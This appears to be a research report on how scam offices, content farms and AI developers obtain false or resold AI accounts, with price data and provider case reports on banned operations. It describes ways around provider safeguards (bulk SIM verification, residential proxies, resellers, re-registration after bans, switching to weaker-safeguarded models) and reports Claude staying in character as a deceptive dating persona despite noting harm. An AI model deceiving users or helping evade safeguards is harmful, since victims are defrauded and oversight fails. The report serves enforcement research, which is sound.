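A server's location can be even less informative. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* traced 11 of 14 domains in a Canadian scam network to California, but their traffic passed through Cloudflare, an American company that delivers websites for owners who could be anywhere. Nearly 40% of the network's advertisers disclosed no location.

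After X began showing where accounts were based, 404 Media reported that an account called "Ivanka News" was in Nigeria and "Barron Trump News" was in Macedonia. A country label can expose a false American identity, but it doesn't identify the operator or show that two accounts are connected. Sometimes even the country is unknown. *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026) studied 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers to inflame the trade dispute between the United States and Canada, but could conclude only that the operators were "almost certainly" outside North America.

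### Farms and models that remain out of sight

Nobody has a reliable total for the number of content farms. Fact-checkers mostly search in their own languages, so the known networks reflect where fact-checkers work as well as where the farms find readers. Lead Stories found at least 300 pages aimed at Americans, but these can't be added to the Canadian and Dutch counts because the same company may appear in all three. Phương Linh (2026), in *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'*, put BeeUp's holdings at 1,700 pages with 10 million followers, far more than the several hundred pages that the Dutch investigation attributed to it. Fewer farms may target the countries that fact-checkers don't cover, since Ngo remarked that pages aimed at many countries earn too little, but the clickbait boom in Myanmar is a reason not to rely on that.

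The counts also don't show which AI provider a farm uses. Pangram's software can detect that a model probably wrote an article, but the article contains no record of the account used to generate it. Even if investigators confidently identified a commercial model, they wouldn't know whether the farm had bought access directly or through a reseller.

Investigators could send the articles to AI companies and ask them to search their records for matching text. This would work best with recent posts. OpenAI, for example, keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, so most of an archive covering more than a year would fall outside that limit. Translation and editing would hide some of the remaining matches. But a farm still publishing hundreds of posts a day keeps producing new text to search for, and several matches in one account would be much stronger evidence than a single match.

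## The market in false accounts and resold AI access

A content farm with 25 writers could open 25 AI accounts in its employees' names. If the provider bans those accounts or doesn't sell to customers in the farm's country, the farm needs accounts that don't appear connected to it. It can buy what a new account requires, such as a phone number, or pay a reseller for access through someone else's accounts. Sellers of both advertise in public, so researchers can record their prices and buy small amounts to test what they deliver.

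### How the Cambridge index collects prices

Businesses known as SIM farms have made SMS verification cheap to pass. They keep thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers and sell the codes that websites send to those numbers.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of one such code. A script collects sellers' listed prices and the number of verifications they have on offer for each combination of platform and country. The first public version, released in July 2024, covered 546 platforms in 198 countries and regions. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose five of the top ten for the price index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* instead gives four vendors at any one time, with others in reserve.

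COTSI weights its averages by stock, which can make an account look cheaper than it is. Suppose one vendor offers 900 phone numbers at 5 cents each and another offers 100 at a dollar each. The weighted average is 14.5 cents. If the platform rejects all the 5-cent numbers, anyone who wants a working account has to pay a dollar.

Quality varies widely between suppliers. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. Anton Dek, one of the study's leaders, attributes much of the gap to the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. Companies sell virtual numbers to businesses in bulk. These numbers are cheap, but they often carry metadata that reveals their origin, and many platforms now block them. A physical SIM from an ordinary phone company is much harder to distinguish from a normal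 customer's.

If both suppliers charged the American average of 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a successful verification would cost about $1.24 from the supplier with the 21% success rate and no more than 29 cents from the other. COTSI's notes list several of the leading vendors as suspected of selling virtual numbers or reselling other vendors' stock, so the average prices probably cover both good numbers and nearly useless ones.

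### What a phone number costs

*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025, presented the index's first major results, which cover the year to July 2025. The last column below shows the cost of 5,000 verifications at each country's average price. That is about enough verifications for one of the account pools that Anthropic banned in 2026.

| Country | Average price per verification | 5,000 verifications |
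|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $24,650 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $16,200 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1,300 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $500 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $400 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A Japanese number costs about 19 times as much as an American one, so a business that can use either will buy the American one.

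WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, including its country code, to other users, so someone who wants to pass as Japanese there needs a Japanese number. Verifications averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram worldwide, compared with 10 cents for Instagram and X, where an account registered in one country can easily address readers in another. AI accounts are similar to Instagram accounts in this respect because only the provider sees the customer's number, so a scam office can choose the cheapest country that the provider accepts.

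A seller can also use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Dek says sellers recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from all the others. Verifying an account on a less popular service may therefore cost far less than a SIM card.

### AI companies in the index

The COTSI index lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications, in the same category as Amazon Web Services and Google Firebase. Its methodology gives no price for OpenAI and names no other AI company. The published averages come mostly from social networks, shops and other consumer services, so an AI account could cost more or less than these averages.

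A phone number may also be only part of the cost of a false account. Qian (2026) writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that registering with Anthropic requires a phone number, a foreign bank card and a matching billing address. Since April 2026, the company has also asked selected users for a government identity document and a live selfie.

Fraudsters can get past these checks by faking the documents or by paying real people. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the verification in person. The closest published price is for accounts at Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to confirm that each user is unique. Black-market sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. At $30, a verified identity for an AI account would cost more than a hundred times as much as the average American phone code, so a selfie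 check could add far more to a click farm's costs than a text-message check.

### Why resold access is so cheap

A reseller pools many accounts and spreads its customers' requests across them. Qian, who relied on desk research and informal conversations, found Chinese resellers charging 70 to 90% less than the official price. Hardly anyone in this trade runs the whole supply chain. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others sell phone verifications or payment cards, and the reseller connects the accounts to paying customers, including smaller resellers. Herman's follower business near Jakarta depended on a similar chain.

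Part of the discount comes from AI and cloud companies' own offers. Resellers collect free credits meant for new customers, or split one flat-rate subscription among several people. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service that pools accounts with promotional cloud credits and charges 5 to 15% of the official price. Its operators accidentally exposed a page showing 872 active users. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, but the reseller described its use of free credits on its own website.

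Some of the other access on sale is stolen. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that someone who steals an API key can use it or resell access while its owner pays. Many providers bill at the end of a cycle and set no limit on use, so the owner may notice the theft only when the invoice arrives. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that one hacking group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

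Resellers may also sell their customers' conversations as training data. According to Qian, some Chinese developers say the real profit comes from these sales and that cheap access is only a way to attract customers. It is unclear how common this is, though Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought such transcripts and that another, MiniMax, ran its own reseller through a shell company.

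Many of the customers are students, professors and programmers who can't buy the models directly in China. They break the provider's regional rules, but most have nothing to do with scams, and misusers can hide among these customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found state-linked hackers pooling accounts and using software to register new ones.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

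The best figures on the number of accounts in this market come from Anthropic's 2026 accusations against several Chinese AI companies. Anthropic said they used false accounts to copy its models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes expert engineers and a great deal of computing power, and the answers don't have to deceive anyone, so it isn't low-skill misuse. The campaigns are relevant because the companies bought access from the kind of reseller that also serves scammers such as the dating-app studio, although Anthropic hasn't shown that the studio and the AI companies used the same one.

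Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. One reseller managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

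Alibaba's campaign was larger. In a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

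Dividing exchanges by accounts and days shows how differently the campaigns used their accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | about 26 |
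| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one relay of its customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active for the whole period. If the provider banned some accounts early, the others did more. Even so, the averages vary widely, from six to 850 exchanges a day. An account with 850 sends a request about every 100 seconds around the clock, which is too much for a person typing but normal for a programmer's automated coding tool. Six a day is consistent with an office worker who occasionally wants help with an email. A daily limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also block a large share of ordinary customers.

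### What gave the accounts away

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with the same patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic thought the operators were probably spreading the work across accounts to increase capacity and avoid detection. Moonshot was harder to catch because it used several types of account and reached the models by different routes. The metadata of Moonshot's requests (information sent along with the text) matched the public profiles of its senior employees.

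Anthropic also found repeated prompts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, stand out. MiniMax's timing was further evidence, since it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Some of these signals would be less useful against a scam office. Its employees probably don't have public profiles as AI researchers, and they have no reason to switch quickly to each new model if the old one translates well enough. Repeated prompts are a more promising signal, because scammers reuse scripts and a dating app with fake profiles has standing instructions for them.

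When a reseller is involved, payment and timing can link accounts that different customers use. A shared bank card may connect thousands of accounts, but it identifies the reseller, whose customers might include a physics student as well as a romance scammer. One customer's requests may also be spread over many accounts, so to find the scam, the provider has to look for the same script across all the reseller's accounts.

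Providers can find some false accounts before anyone uses them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports more than 105,000 automated attempts in one month of 2026 to sign up with an AI video company that offered free trials. The attempts came from 251 network addresses, about 420 per address, and many used disposable email services. But the most common email service was QQ, a popular Chinese provider, so banning every email domain involved would also have blocked many real people.

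Careful operators avoid sending hundreds of sign-ups from one IP address by using residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Many of these connections have no history of abuse, and blocking one may also block the household that uses it. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers instead look for network data associated with services that combine many AI accounts.

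Account locations, grouped by country, can hint at reselling. Most of the accounts behind Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, and Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. That may partly reflect resellers, but Singapore also has many technology companies, so the national figure can't identify individual false accounts.

### What happened after the bans

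Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that Alibaba was using a reseller with other large customers.

This is a clear case of displacement to new accounts. The ban may still have had an effect, but Anthropic did not publish how much traffic Alibaba lost during the move or what the replacement cost. Alibaba is an unusually rich customer. A scam office has much less money for spare accounts, though it may not need any if its reseller keeps them. When the provider bans one account, the reseller can send the next request through another, and the office may never notice.

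Qian reports that resellers can restore service within hours because a ban leaves their account suppliers in business. This suggests that bans on individual accounts mainly burden the reseller. They deter its customers only if the reseller raises its prices, becomes less reliable or stops selling.

Zhipu reacted differently. It tried to use Anthropic's Fable model for work on hacking, but the model's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Without being banned, its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, explicitly because they considered the safeguards weaker. A provider would have difficulty deterring a romance scam by worsening results, because its safeguards would have to make ordinary translations worse.

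Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can ban the whole network at once, although the accounts keep working while it investigates. It may also require identification from accounts that show signs of resale, and it bans those that fail to provide it.

### What the buyers actually receive

A reseller's customers can't easily tell which model answers them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic audit of such services in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They searched the code published with academic papers and found 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the resellers, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

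The team tested three of the resellers in depth. It sent a fixed set of questions to eight models at each one and compared the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 reseller-model combinations, 11 (46%) failed the test, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions.

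Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers used it directly, but only about 37% through the resellers. Poor results alone don't prove that a reseller swapped the model, because the reseller might have changed the settings or instructions.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models at 20 resellers, half of which charged less than the official price. The researchers chose questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper ones often missed. Seven of the ten low-price services gave significantly different results from the official model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the link between price and quality is plausible but not firmly established. When the researchers repeated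 the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a warning.

Neither audit covers the resellers that scammers are most likely to use. Zhang's team found its services through academic papers, and Wu's team excluded services that accepted only cryptocurrency or had no English website. Neither team examined who else bought from the services it studied.

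The substitutions still matter for misuse. Several of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' tests resembled those of open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM, even though the customer had asked for an OpenAI model. A scammer who buys "GPT-5" from such a reseller may be using an open-weight model, and OpenAI would never see the requests. The scammer might not notice, because writing a good-morning message requires much less ability than answering a medical exam.

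The reverse also happens. Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. A business that had left Anthropic for Kimi could therefore have reappeared in Anthropic's records without choosing to.

In local tests of two relay programs, *KeyPooling* (2026) found that customers who shared a provider key could benefit from text the provider had temporarily stored for someone else, while separate keys prevented this. The provider's system treated customers who shared a key as one customer, which also makes them hard to tell apart in an investigation.

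### What a price reveals about enforcement

The price of false accounts should rise when a provider makes them harder to open, but it also rises with demand. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, verifications became 12% more expensive for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers think influence campaigns were probably buying more accounts, which could raise prices without any change in either app's enforcement.

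The stock of numbers on offer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it falls both when buyers clear out a vendor's supply and when a crackdown prevents the vendor from replacing it. Sales would be the better guide, since they should rise when demand grows and fall when numbers become harder to supply, but COTSI records vendors' available stock, not their sales.

A crackdown can also remove a price. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but vendors based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries. Part of the market had moved to those numbers, so anyone tracking only Russian prices would have thought the market had disappeared.

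Comparing platforms within one country is more informative. Since the same SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, a new tax on SIM cards should raise prices for most of them together. If only OpenAI's price rises, the company may have started rejecting more numbers, or a new model may have attracted more buyers. If the price rises suddenly just after OpenAI changes its sign-up checks, in a week without a new model, that would be fairly good evidence that the change had an effect.

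Prices for resold access are harder to interpret because the discount has many sources. A reseller that depends on free credits would have to charge more if the cloud company ended the offer, even without any account bans. A fall in price might mean the reseller had switched to a cheaper model.

Customers may pay more than the advertised price. Wu and colleagues found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the small pieces of text that providers charge for) than the official service did for identical requests. Suppose a reseller charges a tenth of the official rate but adds 4,200 tokens to a 100-token message. The customer then pays for 4,300 tokens at a tenth of the rate, which is more than four times the official cost of the input. Businesses that send many short messages, as scam offices do, would lose the most from such a surcharge.

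Average underground prices for AI credentials more than doubled during the year, according to a Google report summarised in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Google links the trade to the high cost of the best models and computing power. Prices might also have risen because providers closed stolen accounts sooner, but the effect of enforcement can't be estimated without the number of sales or the lifespan of the accounts. Some listings are worthless. Okta found a seller who charged $40 for an AI video account and falsely claimed that it came with a paid membership after its trial.

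Market prices don't reflect how long an account lasts, but the provider can measure this. A phone verification bought for 26 cents costs less than a cent a day if the account survives for a month. If the provider bans the account on its first day, the same verification costs 26 cents for that one day.

The effect also depends on how heavily the buyer uses each account. If each account lasted one day, phone verification at the average American price would have cost about 0.03 cents per exchange at Alibaba's peak rate and nearly 5 cents at the rate of Moonshot's relay. Spreading requests over thousands of accounts helps an operator stay under a provider's volume limits, but it also means that early bans add more to the cost of each exchange.

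## What AI companies report about the operations they banned

AI companies sometimes learn what false accounts are used for, because their investigators can read the prompts of accounts they suspect. Anthropic and OpenAI publish case reports on some of the operations they ban, and these reports give the closest view of low-skill misuse from the provider's side.

### A dating service with 4,700 invented members

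The China-based studio behind the fake dating apps sought users in the United States. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps and at least 25,000 people who had talked to them. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of almost two a second. A person who writes one message a minute for eight hours finishes 480 a day, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to write as many.

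The apps made money by selling coins, which users needed once they had used up their quota of messages and matches. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and recorded which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

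About one member in four was a real gig worker, whom the studio paid per message, video call or social media follow. The workers' main job was to do what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera, so that users would trust the other profiles. Even the workers typed little, because a small model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one. That model also scored faces for attractiveness, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures.

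With this arrangement, no provider saw the whole business. The image company would have received requests for portraits, and the small model's provider would have received short chat replies. Anthropic received full conversations, but an honest companion app, whose users know they are talking to software, would send it much the same text. Such an app also gives the model a name and a personality, and may tell it to stay in character whatever the user asks. The studio told its users in the app that the service was fully human, but neither that claim nor the price of the coins appeared in the messages that reached Claude.

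In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read this reasoning might have flagged the accounts involved, but it would have found nothing in most of the traffic.

The studio's programmers may have revealed more than its personas did, because two features of their work have no obvious honest purpose. They used Claude to build the apps, and their documentation described a screen controller that became active only while an app store was reviewing the app. They also varied names in the code across more than 20 versions so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't connect the versions.

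Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway organisations and the accounts that its employees held directly. It also alerted Apple, Google and the other AI companies. The studio got most of its accounts through Chinese resellers, and Anthropic notes that it often removes such accounts through its general enforcement against account abuse. A provider could therefore ban a customer like this for the way it bought access without noticing the fraud.

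### Scam offices in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria

The networks described in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft announcements, manage its accounts, and allocate desks and dormitory places. Some of its staff asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A factory that houses its workers might make the office requests, and a law student might ask about the penalties, but very few customers would make all of these requests.

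One Cambodian group invented investment experts, gave them detailed biographies and had ChatGPT write in their voices. Its staff often pasted in what looked like a victim's message and asked for the persona's reply. Another group sent text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined would find half a dozen members talking, one presented as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole discussion in Chinese and translated it in one block.

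OpenAI had better evidence of the deception than WhatsApp did, because the discussion between the six investors was a single piece of text in ChatGPT, while on WhatsApp it came from several accounts that could have belonged to different people. A scriptwriter might also ask for a translated conversation like this one, but one of the scammers' text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator, who could then see what the scammers were sending to their targets.

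The Nigerian network wanted to advertise to wealthy people in Latin America. It asked ChatGPT how to hide its location. It also directed ChatGPT to a platform's terms of service and asked whether its advertisements complied. Honest advertisers check the rules too, so an investigator who saw only the second request might have trusted the customer more.

Language can be a stronger clue. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a task scam, in which victims pay to unlock earnings from trivial jobs such as liking posts. The banned accounts, probably based in Cambodia, generated recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. A translation agency might also work in all six languages, but its texts would come from many clients and wouldn't all offer high pay for almost no work.

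OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to start again after a ban and change some of their habits. Some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned the investment groups, the operators began generating messages that blamed the ban on a competitor's false reports. If WhatsApp had told OpenAI the date of its ban, a sudden batch of these messages would have been a useful signal.

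The workers who type these requests may not have chosen the job. OpenAI banned another network that was probably in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that journalists and researchers have linked to scam compounds and human trafficking. Criminal groups in the region promise people ordinary jobs, then trap them through debt and coercion. OpenAI couldn't determine how each worker got there. Unlike Herman's employees near Jakarta, who could leave and open their own businesses, a worker held by debt can't quit when bans make the work harder, so bans can deter such an operation only by reducing what its owners earn.

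### A dating agency for Indonesian men

The romance scam with the automated receptionist, which OpenAI calls Operation "Date Bait", also came from Cambodia. The scammers placed social media advertisements for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The receptionist chatbot offered each man a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code. There, a "mentor" pressed him to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and they blocked each victim once he had paid all he could.

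The staff tracked their work in three departments, called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. Their daily reports listed each victim, the workers assigned and the amount they expected to take. OpenAI compares the workflow to a sales programme based on cold contacts, and much of the paperwork would fit one, except for a column for the final amount to extract from each person.

The scammers had limited technical knowledge. They asked ChatGPT how to connect their software to OpenAI's API and how to update their fake dating site. These questions linked the typed and automated parts of the business. Banning only the chat accounts would have left the automated receptionist running, so OpenAI also banned the API customer.

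In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an imaginary data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200. A few payments of that size would add up to the thousands of dollars a day that the scammers mentioned to ChatGPT.

Operation "False Witness", another scam from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. Like the other scam offices, they mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, but they also made fake bar association cards, which are much easier to recognise as misuse than a translated greeting. OpenAI's investigators also had more outside evidence here, because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings.

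### Political comments from a marketing company

The operation most like a click farm appears in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI linked the accounts behind it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The users first asked ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments, usually ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). Most of the comments praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Duterte.

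Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels the operation had created. These accounts had no videos of their own and usually had ten or fewer followers. On Facebook, accounts that typically had no friends posted comments under news stories.

The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches that described the campaign and its results, apparently for current and future clients. In the Manila fieldwork, strategists planned campaigns while other people operated the fake accounts, so a provider might have seen only the planning, which looks more respectable. In this campaign, the same group of ChatGPT accounts contained the plan, the comments and an explanation of what the comments were for.

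The operation posted thousands of comments with little effect. None of those that OpenAI found received more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most received none. The operation generated several hundred comments for one news story that drew about 23,000. If it posted 500, they made up about 2% of the discussion. Its TikTok videos received anywhere from under 100 to more than a million views, but the operation may have bought some of those views, since it was already faking comments.

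A provider can sometimes measure fake activity more precisely than this. In a Chinese operation from the same period, users generated 220 comments with OpenAI's model to accompany a video attacking a Pakistani activist. TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so OpenAI could infer that its model had written most of them.

OpenAI believes that after it banned the Philippine accounts, the same users tried several times to return. It does not report how much they produced in between, so readers cannot tell whether the ban seriously interrupted their work or was only a nuisance.

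There is slightly more evidence about a Russian operation known as "Stop News", apparently run by another marketing company. OpenAI banned it in 2024, but the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes its return. It generated far fewer images with OpenAI's models than before and more scripts for short videos. The users also asked ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models, so the operation had apparently moved part of its work elsewhere while still using OpenAI for the rest. Its audience remained small, and its main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025.

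### AkiraBot's personalised spam

AkiraBot is a program that sends advertising through the contact forms and customer-service chats of small businesses' websites. The messages promoted a service that promised better positions in search results. The service cost about $30 a month and was a scam, according to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam*. *AkiraBot*, by the security company SentinelOne, is based on copies of the program and its logs, with files dating back to September 2024. SentinelOne did not establish who ran the program or where.

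AkiraBot copied text from the target's website and sent it to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, along with a message template. Its standing instruction described the model as "a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". The model returned a pitch that named the business and briefly described it. Each message was different, whereas older spam campaigns sent everyone the same text, which a filter could learn to block.

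AkiraBot's developer put far more work into defeating CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots, and hiding where the traffic came from than into generating the messages. Building the program therefore took skill, but operating it took much less, because its control panel let the user choose a list of websites and watch the results.

The logs listed more than 420,000 targeted websites. One set from January 2025 recorded over 80,000 successful deliveries and about 11,000 failures. At this scale, a spammer can tolerate a very low sales rate. If one in 10,000 of those 80,000 businesses subscribed, the eight customers would bring in $240 a month.

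Every version of AkiraBot used one of two OpenAI API keys and the same proxy service login. OpenAI would have received the same template hundreds of thousands of times, each with a different business name. An agency that writes personalised sales emails for clients could generate similar traffic, but an honest agency would have little reason to keep changing the web address it advertised, as AkiraBot did. The changing addresses would have been a much better sign of misuse than the repeated template, provided they were in the text sent to OpenAI.

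OpenAI disabled "the API key involved" after SentinelOne shared its findings, and said it was looking for associated accounts. Because the keys were part of AkiraBot's code, the operator would have had to replace them before the program could write new messages, a small job for someone able to build it. SentinelOne expected the campaign to keep adapting.

### New cases from autumn 2026

The most recent company disclosures concern governments and rival AI developers more than scam offices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers two networks that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October. The Iranian network placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian network ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, and its local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

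The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. Yet OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations by reach from 1 to 6. It had never disrupted one at that level before. The Philippine operation, with its thousands of AI-written comments, was in Category 2. A provider that ranked the two by how much propaganda they generated would have put the Philippine operation first, even though it had less reach.

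A week earlier, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to copy its model through more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Most of Anthropic's distillation cases involved fewer accounts. The scale of these campaigns suggests that attackers can get false accounts in bulk at both companies.

### Whether skill is still a useful warning

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested whether the dangerous customers in hacking are usually the skilled ones. If they were, a provider could investigate the most technically capable accounts first and leave the others to automatic checks. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact.

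Technical skill was originally part of the risk score, so the researchers removed it before comparing the two. The correlation between skill and the remaining score was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in risk. The number of different hacking techniques a user tried was just as weakly correlated with risk, at 0.27. Risk also did not differ significantly between people who used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool.

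Users' requests were more informative. The 54 users who used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that increase.

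The way Anthropic selected the accounts could make skill look less important than it is. If investigators notice an account only when its user is highly skilled or its requests are plainly dangerous, the data will leave out unskilled people with minor requests, and the unskilled people it includes will be unusually dangerous. Skill and risk might be more closely related among all of Claude's users than among these 832. The score also measures how worrying an account looked to Anthropic, not how much damage its owner did.

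This research did not study spam or romance scams, and its data would not include a scam office that never hacked anyone. But the finding is consistent with the company cases. The "Date Bait" scammers needed help to connect to an API, yet they took large sums from individual victims. AkiraBot's developer, who could defeat several kinds of CAPTCHA, sold a $30 subscription. For this kind of misuse, a provider would learn more from how many people a customer is writing to, and what the customer wants from them, than from the customer's technical skill.

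### How the cases fit the fieldwork

Some of the patterns that researchers found in click farms and political consultancies now appear in AI companies' records, although others are missing.

| What the fieldwork suggested | What the company cases contain |
|---|---|
| Invented profiles that follow a fixed specification | Thousands of dating personas that follow the same conversational stages |
| Quotas for short posts and comments | Bulk orders for political comments of up to ten words |
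| Sales conversations in languages the staff don't speak | Recruitment messages in six languages, and constant translation in scam offices |
| Marketing firms that mix honest and deceptive work | Ordinary marketing copy in the same accounts as the Philippine comments |
| More office work than fake clicks | Staff schedules, performance tracking and desk plans |
| Many small traders who buy from one wholesaler | No clear example among the scam and comment operations |

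The absence of independent traders may be the most important difference. Most of the businesses in these cases had central management and employees, whereas Herman sold followers through hundreds of independent resellers. Perhaps such traders make little use of AI models, or perhaps each of their accounts does too little harm to justify an investigation and has little to connect it to the others.

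The cases also include no business that mainly sold social media followers. An investigator might see nothing wrong with such a firm's advertising and customer service.

### What the companies choose to publish

Anthropic describes the cases it published in September 2026 as the "most notable and novel" it has found and says they aren't typical misuse. A selection like this can leave out routine operations, such as an office that translates greetings all day. OpenAI began reporting networks in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 by October 2025, about two a month. Both companies published these cases to explain how people misuse their models, and readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

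Careless operators are also easier to catch. Suppose 20 of 100 scam offices paste victims' details and staff reports into ChatGPT, and OpenAI catches 15 of them but only five of the 80 careful ones. Three quarters of the offices in its case reports would then be careless, compared with a fifth of all 100. Readers would wrongly conclude that most scammers give themselves away.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. OpenAI can only count the scams it recognises, and a scammer's request often looks like an ordinary translation request. Requests to check a suspicious message are easy to count because users usually say that is what they want. The true ratio could therefore be much lower than three to one.

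AI companies have commercial and political reasons to publicise some cases more than others. In June 2026, OpenAI devoted a report to two Chinese operations that had criticised American data centres and technology policy, and linked one of them to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security. It placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. The finding may well be correct, but OpenAI probably would not have devoted a report to a spam business with equally little influence.

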